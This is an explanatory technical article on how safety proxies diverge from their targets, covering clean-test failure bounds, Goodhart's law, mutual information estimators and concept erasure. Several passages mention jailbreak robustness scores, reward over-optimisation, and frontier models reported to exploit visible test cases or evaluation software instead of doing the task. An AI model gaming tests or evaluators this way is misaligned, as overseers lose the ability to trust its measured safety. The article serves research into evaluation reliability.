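# Gaps between the quantity a safety method targets and the proxy it measures

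## Target quantities, proxies and the ways they come apart

A safety method is usually meant to guarantee something about an ideal quantity, called its target quantity, such as how often a model will fail in use, how much information one variable gives about another, or how large an input change a model can withstand. Often nobody can compute the target quantity, because that would require every possible input, unlimited computing time or an unknown probability distribution. Researchers then measure or optimise a proxy, which is a computable quantity used in its place. The gap is the difference between the target quantity and the proxy, or between the conclusions they support. An estimator is a rule for computing an approximate value of a quantity from a finite sample, as when a pollster uses the average of a thousand answers to approximate a country's average. Psychologists study a related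 problem as construct validity, and medical researchers encounter it when they use surrogate endpoints.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that even an ordinary image classifier involves two substitutions. Its makers care how often it errs, but for computational convenience they minimise the hinge loss, a penalty that grows with how far a prediction falls on the wrong side of a margin. They also use a collection of pictures to stand in for the world, so a cow detector that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand.

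A measurement can rely on a chain of several proxies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied whether a widely used language model will give someone working instructions for making a dangerous substance. They had no access to future users' queries, so they had another model write queries asking for such instructions. To judge whether an answer was useful, they checked it for a telling keyword. Sampling many answers to every query takes a lot of computation, so in most experiments they instead computed the probability of the keyword, or of one particular sentence of instructions, which needs only a single run of the network. Then they extrapolated from at most 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. They acknowledge that the probability of one fixed sentence may not reflect the probability of useful instructions in general. Each of these four steps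 is defensible, but an error in any of them carries through to the final estimate for real users.

### Where a gap comes from

Gaps between target and proxy have five common sources. The simplest is that researchers substitute a different quantity for the target. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a driving model that learns to imitate human drivers. Its imitation score can improve because it predicts routine trajectories more accurately, even while it responds less safely to rare hazards.

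Some measurements give only a one-sided bound, showing that a quantity is at least or at most some value, but not both. For example, if a tester finds an input that breaks a model, the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed search doesn't show that the worst case is good.

Testing on a finite sample can also introduce errors that don't average out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a system whose loss on each case is 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a requirement that the average loss stay at or below 1/2. The system meets the requirement exactly, so the true violation is zero. Suppose an evaluator tests k cases and squares any excess of the sample's average loss over 1/2. Samples that average above 1/2 get a positive score and all others get zero. No negative scores offset the positive ones, so the expected score is 1/(8k), or 0.0125 with ten cases. Averaging the scores from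 ten-case tests of a thousand similar requirements gives a result closer to 0.0125, not to the true value of zero. The evaluator needs more cases per requirement or a different estimator.

The measuring instrument (a probe, an attack, a monitor) may also be weaker than the ideal one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) lists language models' robustness scores against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.95 against a single attempt and 0.37 against 100 attempts, where 1 is best. The two scores come from public sources with different protocols, so the size of the drop is only a rough estimate.

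Finally, people or training algorithms may optimise the proxy. A school that drills pupils for one exam can raise their marks more than their knowledge. This source of error needs separate treatment because the gap can appear after researchers have checked the proxy and found it accurate.

### What a hundred clean tests support

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws 100 inputs at random. Each draw misses the failing inputs with probability 0.99, so the tester will see no failures with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

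A clean run of 100 tests supports "failure rate below about 3%" at 95% confidence. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.95%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean run of 100 would happen less than one time in twenty. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so n clean trials give a bound of about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons when some were claiming zero mortality for their series of operations. A two-sided 95% interval is slightly wider, and the University of York's statistical note *single event* gives its upper limit as 3.6% for 100 cases. Supporting "below 1%" with the one-sided bound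 takes 299 clean tests.

Larger samples tighten the bound on the failure rate, but they are still much smaller than the number of queries in deployment. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists two models that had no failures within a budget of 100,000 evaluations on some of its question templates. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000. Jones and colleagues say deployed language models receive billions of queries a day. At one billion, a failure rate equal to that bound would mean 30,000 failures daily.

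The bound also assumes that the tester recognises a failure on seeing one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises reviewers to ask about detection first when a trial reports no harm.

 If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 100 clean tests support a true failure rate below about 6%, not 3%.

The bound also does not measure the worst case, because it applies to an average over random inputs and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one input in ten million breaks the model, 100 random tests will find no failure 99.999% of the time, but an attacker needs to find only one such input.

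The conclusion that a clean test record supports also depends on the exact target. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and that fails all ten test attempts at each one. From this record, an evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task over a certain number of deployment attempts is at most 1%. That number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates are no higher in deployment than in the test, which the test does not check.

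Testers can learn more from tests with no failures if they record more than pass or fail. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each query, which can be small without being zero. The largest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of queries, so they fit a line through the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to forecast the largest probability in a bigger set of queries. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Unlike the 3/n bound, the method relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

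### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with spreading it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

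Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error. Selecting the cases with the highest M favours both high G and large errors, so G falls short of M in the selected cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, then by Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, G averages about m × a/(a + b) among cases with M above a high threshold m. With a = 4 and b = 1, that is 0.8m. Selecting for higher M still raises G, but by less than M rises, and a user who knows the variances can correct for the difference.

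This result depends on the shape of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal G. In that case, selecting for ever higher M drives the expected value of G to zero.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were related. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so a rule linking its readings to storm damage fails for the strongest winds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language-model training, where it is called reward over-optimisation. Early in training, high scores from the learned evaluator correlate with good answers. Strong optimisation then produces kinds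 of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the target. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the metric without improving what they learn. Less obviously, a planner who uses a wind-speed model to choose sites for windmills changes the wind by building many of them there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, an evaluator may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

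Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard example, which may not be historical, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The 2022 *Scaling Laws* paper did not study this form because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a later report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on frontier models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. They also warn against assigning one of the four labels based on symptoms alone, since an odd score can have several causes.

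### Why detecting a gap takes a second measurement

The proxy alone is not enough to detect a gap between it and the target, so Ulurmak and Kurban require an external measure of the target that is not merely a transformation of the proxy. If that measure reuses the same test questions or the same automated judge, shared errors can make the two measures agree and hide the gap. Disagreement is not conclusive evidence of a gap either, because the second measure is also noisy, so they ask for repeated measurements of the target.

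A proxy can be hard to check when its target cannot be observed directly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book, gives the example of temperature, which scientists infer from something they can see, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. They need a law connecting the two, but testing that law would require already knowing the temperature. Under the same conditions, thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees read 50 with mercury, 44 with alcohol and 26 with water. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether instruments of one type agreed with each other, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other. This test can expose a bad instrument, but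 it cannot rule out an error that all instruments of the type share. For that, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes calibration against an instrument that works on a different principle, such as a gas thermometer for a mercury one.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window of training, and treats a drift towards zero as a warning. The calculation needs the true reward for every output in the window, so researchers who have only the proxy can't use it. The correlation can also mislead. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell-curve case, it falls to zero among the selected outputs while the value of the goal keeps rising, so researchers need to watch the level of the true reward as well.

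Researchers sometimes know the target and can check a proxy against it. Occasionally the two coincide, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example of proving a precisely stated theorem when a sound proof checker decides success.

### Activations, probes, KL divergence and mutual information

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the results of earlier layers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information. If it fails, the information may be missing or in a form too complicated for the probe.

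Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the divergence of "never fails" from "fails at rate p" is −ln(1 − p) per test. In the 100-tests example, where p = 1%, that is about 0.01005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per test, or 1.005 nats in total. Raising e to the power −1.005 gives the 37% chance of a clean record. In the other direction, the divergence of "fails at rate p" from "never fails" is infinite, because failure is impossible under "never fails" and a single one refutes it.

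Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits or nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For a fair coin toss and a report of its result, the mutual information is 1 bit if the report is always right, about 0.53 bits if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 0 if it is independent of the toss. Formally, mutual information is the KL divergence of the two variables' joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent.

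*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises Goodhart's law using mutual information, the number of bits that a proxy reward carries about the true reward. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes catastrophe unless that number is astronomically large. But for any number of bits above zero, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

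## Estimating how much information two variables share

The mutual information of two variables X and Y is

I(X;Y) = E[ln( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) )] = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the first form, p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if X and Y were independent, and E is the average over pairs drawn from the joint distribution. In the second, H(X) is the entropy of X, or the uncertainty about its value, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y.

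Safety and privacy researchers want to know the mutual information between X and Y because it limits what any observer of Y can learn about X. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on Y can increase the information it carries about X. For example, if a company releases data that share 0.01 bits with a secret yes-or-no attribute whose two values are equally likely, no attacker can guess the attribute correctly more than about 56% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Mutual information also captures relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. Researchers who remove a concept from a model's internal representation want the mutual information between the concept and the representation to be zero, while those who monitor a model's written reasoning want it to be high between the reasoning and the output.

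The formula requires the probabilities themselves. For images, text or activations, researchers have only samples, so they need an estimator.

### Lower bounds from a critic

Many estimators for complicated data compute a lower bound. Write p for the joint distribution of X and Y, and q for the distribution in which they are independent, so that the mutual information is KL(p‖q). For any third distribution r, ln(p/q) = ln(r/q) + ln(p/r). Averaging over p gives

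KL(p‖q) = E_p[ln(r/q)] + KL(p‖r).

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound. Now take any bounded function f, called a critic, that scores how well x and y fit together, and set r = q·e^f / E_q[e^f]. The division makes the probabilities in r sum to one. Substituting this r gives the bound that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f].

The two sides are equal when f = ln(p/q). In the earlier example of a coin report that is wrong 10% of the time, a critic could score a when the report matches the coin and 0 when it does not. Real pairs match 90% of the time and randomly shuffled pairs match half the time, so the bound is 0.9a − ln((e^a + 1)/2). With a = 1, the bound is 0.28 nats. The best choice, a = ln 9, gives 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits, which is the exact mutual information.

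In 2018 Belghazi and colleagues proposed the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which uses a neural network as the critic and trains it to raise the bound. MINE computes the first average in the bound from real pairs and the second from shuffled pairs.

Showing that data is private requires an upper bound on the shared information. A lower bound can reveal a leak if it is high, but it may be low only because the critic is weak. For example, a message's public-key encryption determines the message completely, so their mutual information equals the message's entropy, yet no practical critic would find any connection between them.

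### InfoNCE and its ceiling

A second popular bound, InfoNCE, comes from a 2018 paper by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals. It turns estimation into a multiple-choice problem in which the critic is given x and K candidate values of y and must identify the one that occurred with x.

The derivation reuses the argument above. Take x and its true partner y₁, and add K − 1 values y₂, …, y_K from unrelated pairs. The added values carry no information about x, so the whole set shares exactly I(X;Y) with x. Let q now be the distribution in which x is independent of all K values, and let r = q·w, with

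w = e^f(x,y₁) / [ (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(x,yⱼ) ].

For r to be a valid distribution, w must average 1 under q. Putting each of the K values in the numerator in turn gives K weights that always add up to K. The values are interchangeable under q, so each weight has the same average, which must be 1. The bound is therefore I(X;Y) ≥ E[ln w].

The bound has a ceiling because the denominator includes the true partner's own term. The denominator is therefore at least e^f(x,y₁)/K, so w cannot exceed K and the bound cannot exceed ln K. With 128 candidates, a common batch size, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. A critic that picks the true partner every time gets this score whether the variables share 10 bits or 10,000.

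The derivation also assumes that the unrelated values are independent of x. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, point out that practitioners often break this assumption, for instance by taking the wrong answers from the same image as the right one. In a synthetic test where the samples in a batch depended on each other, the InfoNCE value exceeded the true mutual information, so it was no longer a lower bound.

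### The limit from unseen events

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no formula can get past such ceilings if its guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Their theorem covers any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that has, for every distribution, at least a 99% chance of being no higher than the true mutual information. When N is at least 50, that number has at least a 96% chance of being at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, however much information the variables share.

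A sample, like a clean test record, cannot rule out rare events. Suppose a critic gives each pair a score f from 0 to 100, and in a million samples of each kind, every real pair scores 100 and every shuffled pair scores 0. The Donsker–Varadhan formula then gives 100 nats. But an event with a one-in-a-million probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million samples. If shuffled pairs score 100 with that probability, the true average of e^f over shuffled pairs is about e^100 divided by a million, and the bound drops to ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. An estimate from N samples that allows for this possibility can't be higher than ln N.

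The general proof uses entropy. For discrete variables, mutual information is never larger than the entropy of X, so any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. A source with 2^200 equally likely values has 200 bits of entropy. A million draws from it will almost certainly all be different, but the same is true about 99% of the time for a source with only 68 trillion equally likely values, which has 46 bits of entropy. A procedure whose lower bound must hold for the smaller source therefore can't return much more than 46 bits for the larger one.

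For a million samples, the Donsker–Varadhan limit of ln N is 13.8 nats (20 bits), and the general limit of 2 ln N + 5 is 32.6 nats (47 bits). Neither is much use if the variables actually share 200 bits. Guaranteeing that much would require about 10^29 samples even under the looser limit.

This contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples needed to estimate the average of a variable that stays within a known range. The proof used the range of the critic's score f, but the formula averages e^f. If f goes up to M, e^f goes up to e^M, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with M.

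### Giving up the guarantee

The theorem does not rule out estimators that make assumptions about the distribution or offer no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator with no guarantee, based on I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). They fit one probabilistic model to X alone and another to X given Y, measure each model's average log loss (its cross-entropy), and subtract the second loss from the first. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, and its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N even when the entropy is large.

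The estimate is the difference between two upper bounds, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the shared information. It is too high if the model of X alone is worse than the conditional model, and too low if the conditional model is worse.

They compared the estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. Each training step used 128 samples, and ln 128 is 4.85. All values are in nats.

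| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These results are best cases, because the researchers tuned every estimator's settings to bring it as close as possible to the known value. The Donsker–Varadhan and MINE values above 4.85 are also unrepresentative, since both methods were highly unstable when the true value was large. The last column comes from Gaussian models, which suit Gaussian data, but logistic models, which are the wrong family for this data, did almost as well, with an estimate of 104.16 for the largest value.

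On real text, the difference of entropies was about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. Nobody knows the true values. The researchers also shuffled the pairs, which should bring the mutual information to about zero, and got −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these results show an error of a few bits, at least when the true value is small.

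Newer estimators develop the same idea with stronger generative models. MINDE, for example, trains diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It compares a denoiser for real pairs with one for independent pairs, and adds up the squared differences between their outputs over all noise levels to estimate the mutual information. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested MINDE against critic-based estimators and older methods based on distances between neighbouring samples. To get realistic data with a known answer, they drew two related numbers whose mutual information they could calculate, then picked an image of a handwritten digit for each and set its brightness to that number. Because the brightness can be measured from the image, the two images share exactly as much information as the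 two numbers.

No type of estimator was best in every setting. The nearest-neighbour methods beat the critics in low dimensions and needed much less computation, but comparing distances between raw images was too computationally demanding. The critics stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the information was low, but failed when it was high. MINDE could estimate high values but tended to overestimate them when samples were scarce, a risk for anyone trying to show that a representation preserves a lot of information.

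*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) instead assumes that a few underlying factors can capture the dependence between two high-dimensional variables. It shows that neural estimators can be reliable under this assumption, and adds consistency checks, a bias correction and confidence intervals. This does not contradict the theorem, because the paper does not claim that the method works for every distribution. Users have to find out whether the assumption holds for their data.

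### The information bottleneck dispute

A theory of deep learning shows what can happen when researchers treat an estimate as the quantity itself. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had proposed that a good representation T of an input X acts as a bottleneck, keeping the information about the label Y and discarding the rest. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) looked for this process in small networks trained on 12-bit inputs, of which there are 4,096. They tracked the mutual information I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer, estimating both by sorting each neuron's activation, which lay between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins.

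The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data. Their information about the input then fell over a much longer period. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates a network on small random batches of data. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

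However, the falling curves came from the bins, and the true I(X;T) in these networks does not change. Their activation function, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that flattens near −1 and 1 but never stops rising, so different inputs almost always produce different activations, if only in a distant decimal place. Anyone with the exact activations could recover the input, so the mutual information is ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, for practically any setting of the weights. With continuous inputs it would be infinite.

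Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a random input by a weight and applies tanh. As the weight grows from zero, the outputs spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all outputs fall in the two outermost bins, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so the information keeps rising as the weight grows.

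They also tested the rest of the theory. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step, with no random batches, compressed just as much, so the randomness was not the cause of compression. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed while it overfitted, and a linear network generalised well without compressing.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who developed the theory, disputed this on the public review site when Saxe's team first submitted the work to a conference (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). They wrote that the team "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe's team tried two other estimators and still found no compression phase.

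Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, gives a fuller defence. Several groups using different estimators had since reported compression, some of them in ReLU networks, although one group found that it depended on the initial weights and another saw it only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Shwartz-Ziv answers the objection that the true quantity is constant or infinite by arguing that researchers can add noise purely for the measurement, which makes the quantity finite. The thesis also criticises one of the extra estimators that Saxe's team used, because it added the same amount of noise throughout training while the size of the activations changed enormously. This criticism is fair, but it also shows how much the result depends on a noise level that the analyst chooses and that is not present in the network itself.

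Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that freedom by making noise part of the network during both training and use. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights. With a little noise, the network made 50 errors on average on handwritten digits, the same as the ordinary network. They also built an estimator with a proven error bound for such networks. The bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee modest accuracy, so they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

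With this better method, Goldfeld and colleagues did see compression in some networks, and they traced it to clustering. During training, the activations for inputs of the same class move together into tight clusters, until the noise makes them hard to tell apart. Binning also responds to clustering, because clustered activations occupy fewer bins. The earlier experiments had therefore detected a real geometric change in the networks but misnamed it. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression vanished and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression produces generalisation.

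Lorenzen and colleagues later trained networks whose activations can take only a small number of values, so they could compute the mutual information exactly. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in tanh networks compressed, and none did in ReLU networks. The researchers concluded that the original finding was not just an artefact of binning, and that the critics were also right that some networks do not compress. Their exact values apply only to these low-precision networks, not to the ordinary ones that started the dispute.

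Clustering might still be a useful proxy for how well a network generalises, even if it isn't mutual information. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) tests this on 216 small networks. Binned compression predicted generalisation reasonably well in networks with ordinary training. It did much worse once the researchers included networks they had trained to compress, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

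### Training a model to raise the bound

InfoNCE and similar bounds also serve as training objectives. A typical method gives an encoder (a network that turns data into a representation) two views of the same thing, such as two parts of an image, and trains it to raise the bound on the information the two representations share. These methods produced some of the best image representations of their time, and their inventors usually attributed this success to the information the encoder preserves.

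Tschannen and colleagues tested this explanation on handwritten digits, with the top and bottom halves of each image as the two views. They measured the quality of a representation of the top half by how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from it. A linear classifier gets about 85% right from the raw pixels.

In one experiment, the researchers used encoders that are invertible by design, so the input can always be recovered from the representation and the true mutual information stays the same throughout training. Yet both the estimated information and the classifier's accuracy rose as training went on. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make classification as hard as possible. The classifier did worse on its representations than on raw pixels, even though both contained the same information. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything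 in the picture, but a linear classifier could make little use of its bits.

Tighter bounds did not produce better representations either. A more flexible critic brought one of the bounds closer to the true value but gave representations that were barely better than raw pixels, while the simplest critic had the loosest bound and the best accuracy. When the researchers trained two kinds of encoder to reach exactly the same bound, the convolutional one, a design suited to images, produced clearly better representations.

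Their alternative explanation comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. With a simple critic, the InfoNCE formula is almost identical to a metric learning loss. On this view, the representations are useful because of how they are arranged, which mutual information doesn't measure because it stays the same under any invertible rearrangement. In speech recognition, taking the wrong answers from the same speaker works better than drawing them independently, even though it invalidates the bound. This finding also fits the metric learning explanation, but it would be odd if information were the goal.

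The ln K ceiling can still lead an encoder to learn incomplete representations in training. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, observe that successive video frames share more information the more objects they contain, but an encoder can pick the right frame out of a random batch by tracking only a few objects. About 14 bits are enough to distinguish a frame from 127 others more than 99% of the time, and after that, encoding the remaining objects barely improves the objective. Ozair and colleagues found such incomplete representations in several image tasks.

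Their remedy was to change the target by replacing the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. An encoder then can't score well by exaggerating one small difference, and the representations in their tests became more complete. However, the new quantity depends on how one chooses to measure distance between data points, and it no longer limits what an attacker could learn.

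## Removing a concept from a model's internal representation

Concept erasure edits a model's activations so that they no longer carry information about an attribute, such as a person's gender. A hospital might do this before sharing activations with outsiders, and an employer might do it to keep a hiring model from relying on gender. Researchers also use it to see how a model behaves without a concept. The target quantity is the mutual information between the edited activations and the concept, which should be zero. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so researchers usually train a probe to predict the concept from the edited activations and call the erasure successful if the probe does no better than guessing. This proxy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, because a different probe might still recover the concept.

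### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). A linear probe predicts the concept from a weighted sum w·h of the activations h, where w is a vector of weights scaled to length one. INLP trains such a probe and then replaces every h with h − (w·h)w. The weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe makes the same prediction for all of them. Other directions may still carry the concept, so INLP trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

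Each round may also delete useful information that lies along the same direction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-step formula for removing the information that linear probes use to predict the concept. It relies on a theorem that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The standard losses for training probes are convex.

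The first part of the proof shows that if all class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat every constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss on a class is at least the loss of the average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so equal means give the same average prediction for every class, and always guessing that value does at least as well. The second part shows that if the means differ, a logistic probe can lower its loss by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

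LEACE therefore makes the class means equal:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all linear edits that equalise the class means, this one moves the activations the least in average squared distance. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than chance.

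### The XOR example

Suppose the activations store two independent fair bits, a and b, and the concept is a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. When the concept is 0, the activations are (0, 0) or (1, 1), with mean (½, ½). When it is 1, they are (0, 1) or (1, 0), with the same mean. LEACE therefore leaves the activations unchanged. By the theorem, the best logistic probe gives each class a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. But the two bits together determine the concept, so the mutual information between the activations and the concept is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no concept.

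| a | b | Concept | Linear threshold: 1 if a + b > ½ | Small network: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The small network classifies all four points correctly. The linear threshold classifies three correctly, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the number of errors is not a convex loss. Ravfogel and colleagues define successful erasure by accuracy, so by their definition the concept is still exposed. But INLP trains its probes with convex losses, so it would stop in the first round without removing anything.

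Erasing a concept at one layer does not keep it out of later ones, because later layers can make it linearly readable again. For example, if the concept is the XOR of two bits, a and b, and the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe can read the concept perfectly as a + b − 2ab.

### Making the reader part of the target

One response is to change the target. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define V-information, which measures how much a reader with limited abilities can learn. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader. H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve on the concept Z without the activations, and H_V(Z|h) is the lowest with them. The V-information is the difference:

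I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h).

In the XOR example, V-information is zero if V contains only logistic probes and one bit if V also contains small networks. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. Processing the data, such as computing ab in a layer or decrypting a message, can increase V-information but not mutual information. V-information is also easier to estimate. For many common choices of V, the estimation error with N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

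If V contains only logistic probes, LEACE achieves its target exactly on the data used to fit it. Whether it is fair to redefine the target this way depends on how the activations will be used. Ravfogel and colleagues apply INLP just before a classifier's last layer, which is linear, so a linear V is reasonable there. If a hospital publishes activations, a linear V is too narrow because recipients can train any probe.

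Erasure in the middle of a deep network is harder to judge because the later layers are non-linear. Belrose and colleagues point to research suggesting that networks store many features along linear directions, in which case linear erasure might be enough. However, they leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to store the concept non-linearly instead, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

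### Recovering erased attributes

A new classifier can sometimes recover a concept even if it is no stronger than the one used to remove it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets. Meanwhile, a second network, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race (inferred from location and wording) from the encoder's activations, and the encoder learned to make it fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance (50%). Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on new tweets. In three other combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%. This is probably because the encoder had learned to evade one particular adversary, which had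 to keep adjusting as the encoder changed.

Nonlinear classifiers recover much more of a removed concept than linear ones do. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

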